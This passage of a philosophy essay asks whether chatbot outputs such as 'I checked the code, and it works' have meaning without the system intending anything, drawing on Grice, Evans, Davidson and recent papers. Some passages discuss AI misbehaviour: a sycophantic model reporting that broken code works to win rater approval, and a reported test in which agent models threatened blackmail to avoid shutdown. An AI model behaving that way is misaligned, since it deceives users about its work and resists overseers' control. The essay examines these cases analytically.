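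Words that depend on context are a harder test, because on the usual view the speaker's intention determines what "it" or "she" refers to. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of discourse determine this too. Their best example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", although the sentence would make sense if "her" referred to Thatcher. They still hear a mistake if the speaker explains that he meant Thatcher. A rule that matches the object of one clause with the object of the other seems to override both the sensible reading and the speaker's intention. If such rules are general, "it" in "I checked the code, and it works" refers to the code without anyone intending it to. "I" is harder, because a rule that it refers to whoever produces the sentence doesn't settle who or what that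 is.

Stone and Stojnić argue against looking for the missing intentions in the company that built the chatbot, because nobody there decided that a particular "it" should refer to a particular piece of code. That approach does work for older programs that turn data into text, such as those that write weather forecasts from simulation results, because their designers decided which words should go with which data. A chatbot company may well intend its chatbot's replies to be English. But if that general intention is enough, English itself determines what the replies mean, and this explanation is hard to distinguish from Stone and Stojnić's own.

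Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar" and compare a chatbot to a chess program. The program doesn't intend to follow the rules of chess, but its outputs are chess moves because its designers built it to act in accord with the rules. Their argument is weaker where it relies on slips of the tongue, because the people who make them usually do mean what they say. Slips show that a word can have its meaning on an occasion when nobody intends it, but not that something that never intends anything can use words at all. For that, Stone and Stojnić have to rely on their account of how a producer selects words. Examples of human error won't persuade a sceptic who insists that only a mind can make the selection count as a use of English.

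### New sentences and new names

A photocopy of a letter is meaningful because the letter was, and nobody thinks the photocopier meant anything. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ask whether a language model's text could get its meaning in the same way. They think the analogy holds even though a chatbot, unlike a photocopier, writes sentences that nobody has written before. In their view, the new sentences are intelligible because the sentences people wrote were, so the new text depends on the meaning of the old text even where it copies only words and patterns.

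Newly coined names are harder to explain by inheritance. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to give a real historical figure a new name and describe him. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text had used it for him, so the model had no reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that the model itself intended to refer to Robespierre.

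Stone and Stojnić reply by imagining a friend who plays the same game. The friend produces much the same description of Marion Starlight, hoping to describe the politician Paul Barras, but has misremembered the facts. They think the text is still about Robespierre, because he is the one it fits. If they are right, the model's text can also be about Robespierre without an intention to describe him. Not everyone will agree, since one could also say that the friend has described Barras badly. Kripke's theory offers a more modest reply. He allowed people to introduce a name by a description, and the words in this description have inherited meanings that pick out Robespierre. That leaves open whether a model can introduce a name, or whether the user did so by making the request.

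Coding replies contain simpler cases. Suppose a chatbot writes a function, calls it `tidy_list`, and adds "`tidy_list` now handles empty lists." Even if the name is new, its reference is clear, because the rules of the programming language tie it to the definition a few lines above. Convention fixes what the name refers to here, in the way Stone and Stojnić claim, and guessing at the chatbot's intentions would add nothing.

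### How much change would break the link

Evans used the name "Madagascar" in 1973 to show that following Kripke's chain can lead to the wrong referent. On the account he followed, the name once referred to part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo misunderstood sailors and applied it to the island. Polo presumably intended to use the name as they did, and so did everyone who learned it from him. Kripke's rule therefore seems to imply that the name still refers to part of the mainland, when it now refers to the island.

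Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information people associate with it. Nearly everything people now believe about Madagascar comes from dealings with the island rather than from the sailors, so the name refers to the island. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever recommended removing from such theories whatever is peculiar to human minds. If beliefs are removed from Evans's rule, a name used by a system would refer to the dominant source of the information the system has stored with it. Koch applies this to language models, where the stored information is roughly statistics about the words that surround the name. Its source is whatever the people who wrote the training text got their information from, which for "Madagascar" is again the island.

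RLHF could weaken this inheritance. Koch relies on pretraining to keep a model's use of words in line with ours, and he grants in a note that developers could in principle train a system to deviate. RLHF rewards aren't designed to preserve past use. Stone and Stojnić observe that a reward model might favour certain words regardless of what they mean in context. They imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds that he thinks it's P. A sycophantic chatbot replies "Yes, it's Q", because "yes" earns approval even where it doesn't fit.

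Rewards mostly change how often a model writes a sentence, which needn't change what the sentence means. For example, raters who never run the code can reward a model for saying "it works", so that it says this much more often after writing broken code. A person who started saying "it works" that freely would be careless or dishonest, but we wouldn't conclude that she meant something new by it. The model still has everything it learned from text about working radios and working programs, and presumably still answers "no" when asked whether a program works if it crashes on opening.

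On Evans's rule, the link would break only if something other than working things became the main source of the information the model has stored with "works", across most of its uses and not just at the end of coding replies. Evans didn't think the main source was simply the one that supplied the most information, so no percentage marks the point where the link breaks. It would clearly break in a model that had swapped "it works" and "it's broken" everywhere, used each consistently, and drew the matching conclusions from them, so that its words resembled the aardvark's name.

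Such a swap would probably be hard to produce with RLHF. Suppose that after a successful repair the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write "it works" as "it's broken". With β = 1, the ideal policy favours "it's broken" only if its reward is higher by more than 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. The reward model would assign that gap if it predicted that raters would choose "it's broken" about 999 times in 1,000. With β = 0.1 the penalty is much weaker, and raters would need to choose "it's broken" only about two thirds of the time. Either way, they would have to prefer the wrong word, and raters who read English will usually prefer the right one. Smaller shifts in word use have to be measured, but they would need to become much larger to amount to such a swap.

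The word's meaning in English is even harder to change. Green notes that a few speakers can't change a word's meaning by misusing it, but many can. "Beg the question" used to mean only "assume what is in dispute", but so many people used it for "raise the question" that it now means that too. Unlike one eccentric speaker, one chatbot may talk to millions of people. If they learned from it to say "it works" of anything that looked finished, and understood each other when they did, the English word would eventually acquire that meaning. The sentence "it works", said of code with a hidden bug, would then have a true reading whether the chatbot or a person said it.

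### What the inherited meaning leaves open

Stone and Stojnić imagine the same conversation coming from a demon with a human-like mind, a simple program that stitches together passages from a library, and an actual chatbot. On their view, the sentences mean the same in all three cases, which they count as an advantage. We can therefore call a chatbot's claim false without first settling what kind of thing made it. Stone and Stojnić do this with a conversation in which ChatGPT praised essays it hadn't read.

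So we can't tell from a sentence's meaning which of the three we are talking to. A person is sincere when she believes what she says. The demon could be sincere or lying, but the program that stitches passages together could be neither. Whether the chatbot could be either is a question about the system, and Stone and Stojnić set that question aside.

A programmer also can't judge from the meaning of the sentence how far to rely on it. Depending on the rewards used in training, one chatbot may write "it works" almost only after working code, while another may often write it after broken code too. If the inheritance view is right, the sentence means that the code works in both cases, and she would need to know how each chatbot came to write it, or run the code herself, to find out which one to believe.

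## The case that outputs are meaningless without intentions

On the inheritance view, "I checked the code, and it works" keeps its English meaning even if no human or machine intended anything by it. Many philosophers find this hard to accept because they think words have meaning only through what speakers intend. Their case starts from Grice's account of what it is for someone to mean something.

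### Grice's conditions

After rejecting the causal account, Grice proposed that a person means something by an action only if he intends the action to make somebody believe it and intends that audience to recognise his intention. He added the second condition because the first is too weak on its own. Someone might leave B's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will think B did it. He intends to produce a belief, but he hasn't told the detective anything, and the handkerchief doesn't mean that B is the murderer.

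The analysis is still too broad. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a platter, he intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt intends her to recognise this intention. But he has shown her that John is dead rather than told her.

Grice compared showing Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X and drawing him a picture of it. The photograph would convince Mr X even if he came across it by accident. The drawing might be a doodle, so it gives him a reason to believe what it depicts only if he thinks the person who drew it is trying to inform him. Grice held that the drawing, unlike the photograph, means something in the non-natural sense.

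As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* states the resulting analysis, a speaker means that p by an utterance if she intends

1. the utterance to make some audience believe that p,
2. the audience to recognise that she intends this, and
3. this recognition to be the audience's reason for believing that p.

The planted handkerchief fails the second condition, while Herod's charger and the photograph fail the third.

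Grice also held that only the speaker's primary intention matters. If I tell a man something in order to get him to act, the action I hope for isn't part of what I mean. Suppose a chatbot trained on approval did intend a programmer to believe that her code works, and hoped this belief would lead her to approve of the answer. By Grice's analysis, the chatbot would mean that the code works, and the approval would only be its motive for saying so.

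Stone and Stojnić, who think chatbots' sentences are meaningful anyway, give several reasons to doubt that chatbots have such intentions. A reward model scores particular texts, and it isn't guaranteed to consistently favour texts that convey one proposition over texts that convey another. Intending something also seems to involve a commitment that rules out conflicting options, and it isn't clear that training for high scores produces one. The rewards also reflect what raters as a group preferred, not whether the current user came to believe anything, let alone by recognising an intention.

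Grice's conditions may be too strict even for people. A student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo was fought in 1815 isn't trying to make the examiner believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a railway employee who reads out departures without caring whether any passenger believes her. She still means that the London train leaves at four. A sceptic would reject a comparison between her and a chatbot, because she understands the announcement and the sceptic won't grant that the chatbot understands anything.

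A sentence may mean something even if the chatbot that produced it means nothing by it. Grice explained the meaning of a sentence by what people usually intend to convey with it, and people usually intend "it works" to convey that something works. His theory therefore doesn't imply that "it works" is meaningless when a chatbot produces it. To reach that conclusion, a sceptic has to show that a sentence has meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer intends something then.

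### The octopus

In an earlier argument, published in 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller held that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, which involves a relation between words and what speakers want to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually answers one of the islanders in place of the other. It can make small talk and even praise her plans for a coconut catapult, but it can't give a useful reply when a bear attacks her and she asks for help.

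The blogger anotherpanacea writes in *Denotation Without Answerability* that the conceptual roles Piantadosi and Hill appeal to would help a little here. A model that had learned how "big" relates to "small" and "safe" to "dangerous" could at least suggest a smaller coconut, or ask what colour the bear was before advising her to climb a tree.

Chatbots have processed far more text than two islanders could send, including a great deal about bears, and can give sensible advice about bears. The octopus's failure therefore predicts their behavior poorly. Bender and Koller could still be right about meaning, because a system could give good advice by reproducing patterns in what people have written. Mandelkern and Linzen reply more directly that the training text consists of words with histories of use, not bare forms. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore look for an argument that would hold even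 if speakers can borrow the reference of their words from other people.

### Why a sentence might need an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that an output has a literal meaning only if its producer has the right intentions and other attitudes, and that language models can't have them. Their evidence for the first premise begins with ambiguity. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window," believing that she is looking at an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and her hearers naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most of us would still judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention determines what "bat" meant.

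Pronouns and adjectives like "tall" raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", we would normally take "she" to be Maya, but we may take "she" to be Sita if we know that Sita can't see far without her glasses. "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that without an intention there is no fact about what such sentences express.

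These examples might show only that some words need an intention. To extend the argument to all words, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a string of letters could have any meaning in some possible language. Conventions give it a meaning in an actual language, but something must determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about a car's trunk in British English. They hold that the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking, though her audience limits what she can mean. In Toronto, she can't mean a car's trunk if she has no reason to expect her listeners to understand her.

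Stone and Stojnić can accept the verdict about Sita's bat without accepting the explanation. On their view, she used the word for the animal because her speech production selected that entry. They also hold that meaning can differ from intention, as in the case of the doctor's misdirected text message.

However, their rules sometimes determine what a pronoun refers to only once we know which connection the speaker made between clauses. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence is comparing what Phil and Liz did. The connection a person makes presumably depends on what she was thinking, which is close to an intention. A chatbot may or may not have an internal state that favours one reading. If it doesn't, Hattiangadi and Schoubye could be right that "him" has no definite reference there, but that wouldn't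 make "Liz" or "poked" meaningless.

The step from "boot" to every word is the weakest part of the argument. Canadian and British English agree about most words, so failing to choose between them would leave the meanings of only a few words undecided. The other possible languages, in which "it works" means something very different, have no speakers, and on the inheritance view the chatbot's words didn't come from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to show that only an intention, and not a history of use, can connect an output with actual English. Grindrod concludes instead that communicative intentions may be one route to meaning but not the one language models take.

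### Whether models have implicit intentions

Nobody in this dispute thinks that speakers consciously plan every sentence. Grice said that explicit linguistic intentions are comparatively rare, and that we take a speaker to intend what her words normally convey unless we have good reason not to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes. On their account, a speaker's implicit beliefs about what words mean consist in a correspondence between her words and her concepts, and her implicit intention consists in a thought of hers explaining what she says. If a thought about the flying animal leads Sita to say "bat", she intends the animal.

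They argue that language models lack even this, partly because of how models break up text. A tokeniser divides text into frequently occurring pieces, such as "Ja", "ck" and "son", and these often aren't whole words. Each piece then gets a fixed vector, so "bat" has the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment.

That is true of the vectors that enter the model, but the later layers change them. In a step called attention, the model calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one and mixes in information from the most relevant, so "bat" will have a different vector after a paragraph about caves than after one about cricket. Stone and Stojnić cite studies that found models distinguishing fine-grained word senses this way. They add that people also have to find words in an unbroken stream of sound, where "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want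 to rack it".

A sceptic can answer that distinguishing two uses of "bat" doesn't connect either of them with animals. This is fair, but it is a point about what gives internal states their content, and the fixed vectors no longer support it. The complaint about ambiguity still applies when the context favours neither sense, because the model may then be in a state that could lead to either continuation.

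Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that because models are trained to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs the models have are about which tokens go together, and any implicit intention is to predict the next one. This argument relies on describing all training as token prediction, which doesn't fit RLHF. It also relies on inferring what internal states represent from the training objective, an inference that Piantadosi and Hill reject.

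Their last argument is about sampling. A program chooses each token partly at random from the probabilities the model assigns. Sita also has a choice of words when she tells someone which subway train to take, but all her options say the same thing, while a model's options may contradict each other. If a chatbot says that Madrid is the capital of Spain every time and changes only the wording, its options differ in the way Sita's do, so the argument counts less against that output than against one whose content varies. For "it works", we could repeat the request a hundred times and see how often the verdict on the code changes.

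The best case that models have implicit intentions uses Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition. In the experiment by Merullo and colleagues, adding a vector to a model's internal state for China tended to make the model answer "Beijing", so an internal state explains which city the model names. If that state represents the city and not just the word, it seems to meet the definition of an implicit intention to say something about the city. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that it represents the city, because they think a model stores only information about sequences of tokens. The dispute about intentions then depends on whether a model's internal structure or its trained functions can give its states content.

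Such a state would still not meet Grice's requirement, because it need not involve an audience. Hattiangadi and Schoubye likewise say that a speaker needs some beliefs about how others are likely to interpret her words.

### Whether models can have intentions about minds

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026), the philosopher Tiehen argues that language models can't have intentions about an audience's beliefs. A speech act is something we do in saying something, such as asserting, asking or requesting. On the view Tiehen adopts, a speaker who asserts that it is raining must intend her hearer to believe it because he recognises that intention. She therefore needs a theory of mind, an understanding of beliefs, desires and intentions. Tiehen takes no position on whether models have other kinds of intentions. He grants that the sentences they produce have their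 conventional meanings, but denies that the models mean anything by them.

He takes a theory of mind to be a causal theory, according to which beliefs and desires combine to cause actions. He then relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that no system can learn causal relations from statistics alone. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, illustrate the problem. The probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. Prayer might cause rain, but droughts might instead cause both the prayers and the rain that eventually follows. The records establish that

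$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{prayer}) > P(\text{rain})$$

but they don't establish that

$$P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{prayer})) > P(\text{rain})$$

where *do* means that somebody intervenes to make the praying happen. Tiehen thinks that models learn only relations of the first kind.

This describes pretraining better than RLHF. During RLHF the model produces an answer and receives a reward that depends on it, so training does use the results of something like an intervention. But the reward usually comes from a reward model, so the model can be rewarded without changing anyone's beliefs. The policy could learn which answers score well without learning anything about how people come to believe what they read.

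The evidence from tests of theory of mind is mixed too. In a typical test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child or model has to say where Sally will look. Tiehen reports that one researcher found in 2023 that GPT-4 did as well as six-year-olds on such false-belief tasks. In another study, it answered 93% of questions about six nested mental states correctly, against 82% for human adults. Tiehen replies that people have to infer mental states because they can't observe them, whereas words like "believe" and "want" appear directly in the text a model processes. The model could therefore answer the questions by learning how those words are used together, without any causal theory of minds.

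*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) provides some evidence that models represent more than the wording of a message. Someone sharing a finished project, for example, may want recognition or an evaluation, and a linear probe recovered which one the sender wanted from the internal states of six models. The result didn't depend on surface features of the message, and it extended to intentions that readers could only infer. Three of the models failed to act on this information by default. Tiehen could accept these results, because a probe can recover someone's intention from a model's state without that state being a causal theory of how intentions work. But the results make it harder to maintain that the models have no information about what a user is trying to do.

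Tiehen would also expect models with a theory of mind to use it all the time, by lying, pleading or making threats to get what they want, and he argues that they don't. He accepts that regular lies or threats of blackmail in pursuit of a goal would be much better evidence than any benchmark. In 2025, Anthropic reported tests in which models from several companies, working as e-mail agents in an invented firm, threatened to expose an executive's affair to prevent him from shutting them down. The situation was contrived, and a sceptic can say that the models were continuing a familiar kind of story. But this is the sort of behaviour Tiehen asked for, so his claim that it is absent no longer gives his argument much support.

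### Ersatz meaning

If outputs are meaningless, we need another explanation of why people understand and learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a chatbot's text to an ant's trail that happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window." In their example, a reader named Sita can't help reading the trail as English, and in doing so she effectively pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. When pressed, she agrees that the trail means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that readers assign through such a pretence "ersatz meaning."

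Suppose a reader asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly. She assumes that "bat" refers to the animal, because that makes the answer relevant and likely to teach her something. Taking it to refer to sports equipment would be a bad way to gain knowledge, but it wouldn't strictly be a misunderstanding, since on this view the answer has no meaning to misunderstand.

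This explains how outputs can be useful, but it changes what we can say when they are wrong. If a chatbot writes "it works" about broken code, on this view the sentence has no meaning, so it is false only under the interpretation that readers naturally give it. This may not matter much in practice, since Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still criticise the output under that interpretation, as they do when they describe hallucinations. Stone and Stojnić consider this way of talking cumbersome. They also warn that if we explain away too much apparent meaning, we may have to conclude that what people say also has only the meaning that others read into it.

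### English with different meanings

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* uses a photocopier analogy to propose a position between ersatz meaning and meaning that comes from the producer's own intentions. Lederman and Mahowald call the meaning of a copy derivative. They think even a program that picks single words by their frequency could produce derivatively meaningful words, but not sentences. For a new sentence to have derivative meaning, the process that produces it must be causally sensitive to whether people can understand the result, and they think language models meet this condition.

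Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a language, English\*, which has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. They argue that if speakers of English\* had written the training text and its statistics had been the same, the model would have had the same weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and given the same outputs. They conclude that the outputs depend on statistics and not on whether anyone can understand them.

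A photocopier would fail this test too, since it would make exactly the same copy of a book if the author had written in English\*. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, because the copier preserves the author's text. They can answer that a language model produces new sentences, which can't get their meaning by being copied. But a supporter of inheritance will say that the two models' outputs are in different languages, since meaning depends partly on history as well as weights.

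The test also holds the statistics fixed, although meaning affects the model through them. If "works" meant "is broken" and nothing else changed, people would write "it works, so I sent it back", and the statistics would differ. They would stay the same only if many other words also changed meaning or the speakers lived in a very different world. By a similar test, a smoke alarm isn't sensitive to fire, because a fire makes no difference to the alarm if the amount of smoke is held fixed.

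Another possible reply, not made by any of the authors discussed here, is that RLHF would make the two models different. Suppose pretraining on English and on English\* has produced identical models, and that "it works" and "it's broken" have swapped meanings in English\*. After a successful repair, each model is equally likely to write either sentence. Both groups of raters run the code. English raters prefer "it works", with a reward gap of 2, and English\* raters prefer "it's broken" by the same amount. With β = 1, the ideal policy raises the probability of "it works" from 0.5 to 0.88 for the English raters and lowers it to 0.12 for the English\* raters. The models now behave differently because the raters understood the words differently. Automatic checks could have the same effect, since the people who write them must decide whether YES or NO should earn the reward for working code.

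A sceptic can reply by choosing a different English\*, in which "it works" means "it has no visible bug". Raters who only read the code would make the same choices in both languages, so the models would still be identical. The appeal to raters therefore excludes only differences in meaning that affect their ratings. It is effective against wild reinterpretations, but much less so against a small difference like this one, which matters to someone whose code has a hidden bug.

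The sceptic can also give the more basic answer that the raters' understanding doesn't carry over to the model. If people kept ants and bred only from colonies whose trails spelled out sentences they liked, then after many generations the trails would depend on what English words mean. Keepers who spoke English\* would have bred different ants. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that no ant had said anything, and that ersatz meaning had merely influenced the breeding. Someone who thinks that selection can give signals a function might disagree, at least if the keepers had favoured trails that correctly reported where food was. Appealing to English\* doesn't answer that view, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to rely on their premise that meaning requires an intention.

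## How interpreters assign meaning to outputs

A programmer who reads "I checked the code, and it works" usually believes within a second or two that her code works. She doesn't notice any reasoning, but she has drawn several conclusions, each assuming more than the last about whatever produced the words.

### From the words to the belief

A programmer who has asked a model about her function first takes the reply to be English, then decides what its words refer to. She takes "the code" to mean her function, and "it" to mean the same thing. A shopper who had asked about a discount code could get exactly the same sentence and would take it to be about the discount.

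Next she assumes that the two halves of the sentence are connected, and that the check showed that the code works. Taken strictly, the sentence could be true even if the chatbot had checked only the spelling of the comments and the code happened to work. Stone and Stojnić illustrate such connections with "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there." Readers take the second sentence to explain the first. If the second sentence is "He likes spinach," they look for an explanation and are puzzled when they can't find one. Stone and Stojnić hold that these connections are part of what the text says. On their view, the sentence about the code would presumably be false if the check had nothing to do with whether the code works. A follower of Grice could say that the sentence is true and only implies the connection, because readers assume that a cooperative speaker is being relevant.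 That assumption has no basis if no speaker is cooperating with anyone.

The programmer then attributes to the chatbot the belief that the code works, which requires her to think it is sincere. Finally, she assumes that this belief rests on evidence. This is a further assumption, because a sincere colleague may have checked the code badly or not at all.

| The reader concludes that | She assumes that | If the chatbot has no intentions |
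|---|---|---|
| The text is English | Its words come from English usage | Survives if words can inherit their meaning |
| "The code" and "it" stand for her function | Something settles what these words refer to | Survives where rules of discourse settle it |
| The check showed that the code works | The two halves are relevant to each other | Survives only if convention connects them |
| The chatbot believes that the code works | The chatbot is sincere | Loses its usual support |
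| The belief rests on a real check | A fault would have changed the reply | The reply may still depend on a check, whether or not there is a belief |

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that if the chatbot has no intentions, even the first two conclusions are part of a useful pretence. But a reader can also reach the last conclusion from a log. If it shows that the system ran the tests and they passed, she has good reason to rely on the code, whatever the chatbot believes or means.

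### Solving for meaning and belief together

On the interpretive view, the best overall interpretation of a speaker determines what the speaker's words mean. The discussion so far has instead treated interpretation as a way to discover a meaning that something else determines.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine prepared the way for this view in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who has no dictionary and hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. She will probably translate the word as "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits too, since such parts are present whenever a rabbit is, and she can adjust her translations of other words, such as "same", to keep everything consistent. Quine held that nothing people say or would say determines which translation is correct, and that no further fact about meaning does either. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

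The choice between "works" and "has no visible bug" is probably not an example of Quine's indeterminacy, which concerns readings that no question could rule out. Here, we can ask the chatbot whether a program with a hidden bug works, or show it a failed test and see whether it withdraws the sentence. Quine thought indeterminacy affected people's words as much as anything else's, but he said that in practice we take the words of our own language at face value, as the programmer does.

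Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, named the project "radical interpretation" in 1973. His interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true and the circumstances in which she holds them true. A speaker holds "It's raining" true partly because of what the words mean and partly because of what she believes about the weather, so the interpreter has to work out both from the same evidence. He does this by adopting the principle of charity, which is the assumption that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's standards. If her beliefs about the weather are usually true, the circumstances in which she accepts the sentence are a guide to what it means.

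*A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) adds two requirements from Davidson. An interpretation must show how sentences are built from their parts, and the interpreter must be able to test it on the evidence available to him, including the objects and events that make sentences true. The second requirement is harder to meet for a chatbot's remarks about rain than for its remarks about code, because the code is in the conversation. An interpreter can break one line of the code, ask again, and see whether the chatbot's answer changes from "it works" to "it fails on empty lists".

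In the example of the chatbot whose rater can't see hidden bugs, "it works" is true two thirds of the time if it means that the code works, and every time if it means that the code has no visible bug. If charity meant counting true sentences one phrase at a time, interpreters would choose the second reading, which is also the one that results when the rewards alone fix the meaning.

But Davidson's interpreter has to make sense of everything the speaker says. If asked, the same chatbot will presumably write that a program that loses data once a month doesn't work, however good it looks. That sentence is false on the second reading. Davidson also thought that interpreters should prefer to attribute errors they can explain, and most programmers in the same position would miss a hidden bug too. So charity gives some reason to prefer the ordinary meaning, without appealing to the history of English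 or to what the company wanted.

David Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974 with a version that gives the interpreter more evidence. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this was never practical with people, but that we can know nearly all the computational facts about an AI system. He proposes a "thought log" that would list a system's goals and judgments as they occur. For a chess program, an entry might record a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. If a coding chatbot wrote "it works", its log could show how confident the system was at that moment that the code worked. Chalmers says that nobody yet has a broad and reliable method for producing such logs. He also notes that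 theories often leave the content of a system's states indeterminate if they rely only on how the system uses those states, as interpretive theories typically do.

We can predict a chess computer's next move from its physics or its program, but it is usually quicker to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. He held that a system really has beliefs if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail, with no further question to settle about what is going on inside it.

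Two people might attribute different beliefs and desires to a chatbot that says of some code, "it works". One might think the chatbot wants to help and believes the code works. The other might think it wants approval and believes that ending on a confident note will win it. They could test this by telling the chatbot, wrongly, that some sound code is broken. The first person would expect it to defend the code, and the second would expect it to give in. Yet on both interpretations "it works" means that the code works, just as "lovely speech" has its ordinary meaning when a flatterer says it. The best interpretation of a chatbot could therefore give its words their ordinary meanings without assuming that it is sincere.

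### Whether outputs are stable enough for beliefs

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) asks whether chatbots behave in ways that justify attributing goals to them. It uses the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions, which explain belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On this view, a chatbot has beliefs only if its outputs are stable enough that the best explanation of them is that they promote goals.

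Goldstein and Levinstein argue that writing text is enough to count as acting, since someone who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. Their main evidence comes from games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that an early ChatGPT model made higher offers as proposer if it had previously played the responder. GPT-4's offers stayed the same, but it asked for a smaller share as responder after playing the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that the models can adapt their plans to other players.

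Coding agents provide richer evidence. They divide a task into parts, run tests, and revise their plans when something fails, so it is natural to say that such an agent believes a certain file contains the bug. But Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications: users set the agents' goals, each session starts afresh, and training, instructions and prompts may leave a mix of tendencies with no clear order among them. The second matters less for products that keep notes about a user between conversations.

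They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. A small change in a question's wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the outputs as various means to one end. Chalmers describes a case where researchers altered a language model so that it put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when the researchers gave it "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". An interpreter who looked only at the travel advice would attribute to the model a belief that the second test seems to contradict.

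Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another agent wrote yesterday. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied outputs. In that case, what the model writes may differ from what it believes, and the instability of its outputs would be evidence of lying. The second reply lets us keep attributing beliefs to the model, but when a chatbot writes "it works", the programmer could no longer infer that it believes so.

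They find that behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires require, but that the evidence isn't decisive. They call for more tests of how well a model's strategies hold up when the prompt changes. That seems right, and coding agents now look better suited to those tests than short games.

Another option is to avoid the question of whether chatbots have beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes chatbots as "quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires", and thinks each one is tied to the memory of a particular conversation. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines quasi-belief exactly as interpretive theories define belief, but offers this only as a definition of a new term. We can then say that a chatbot quasi-believes the code works, whether or not it believes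 anything. The outputs still have to be stable enough to interpret, so the evidence about prompts matters just as much.

### Two rules for choosing a reading

Davidson, Lewis and Dennett all choose the interpretation that makes the best sense of the system, but an interpreter could instead choose the one that helps the reader most.

The second rule descends from the philosopher Timothy Williamson's proposal that the right interpretation is the one that attributes the most knowledge to the speaker. Cappelen and Dever's version in *Making AI Intelligible*, "Interpreter-centric Knowledge-Maximization", maximizes the interpreter's knowledge instead. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adopt much the same rule, on which we should, other things being equal, choose the reading with the greatest expected epistemic benefit for us. They think there is no meaning to discover, so they treat the rule as advice on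 how to pretend well. Cappelen and Dever use it to argue that the outputs really are meaningful, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say they are not clear what motivates this stronger claim.

The rules usually give the same result, as they do for "bat" in an answer about flying mammals. They can give different results for the chatbot that writes "it works" about code with hidden bugs. A reader who knows how the chatbot was trained would gain most by treating the sentence as a report that the code has no visible bug, because that report is reliable. An expert who can already see that for herself might do better to treat the sentence as a hint worth testing.

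Different readers may find different pretences useful, so variation between readers is not a problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. It is a problem for anyone who thinks that benefit to the reader fixes meaning, since the same sentence would apparently mean one thing to a novice and another to an expert. Fixing meaning by benefit could also make false sentences rare. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would teach us something true if we read it as a remark about what many people believe. Cappelen and Dever could reply that we have to choose one reading for a word across all its uses, and that strained readings would make us lose more knowledge elsewhere. That would remove many of these cases, but it wouldn't explain why a sentence's usefulness to us should give it meaning, since tree rings also give us useful information without having the kind of meaning sentences have.

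### Where charity is weakest

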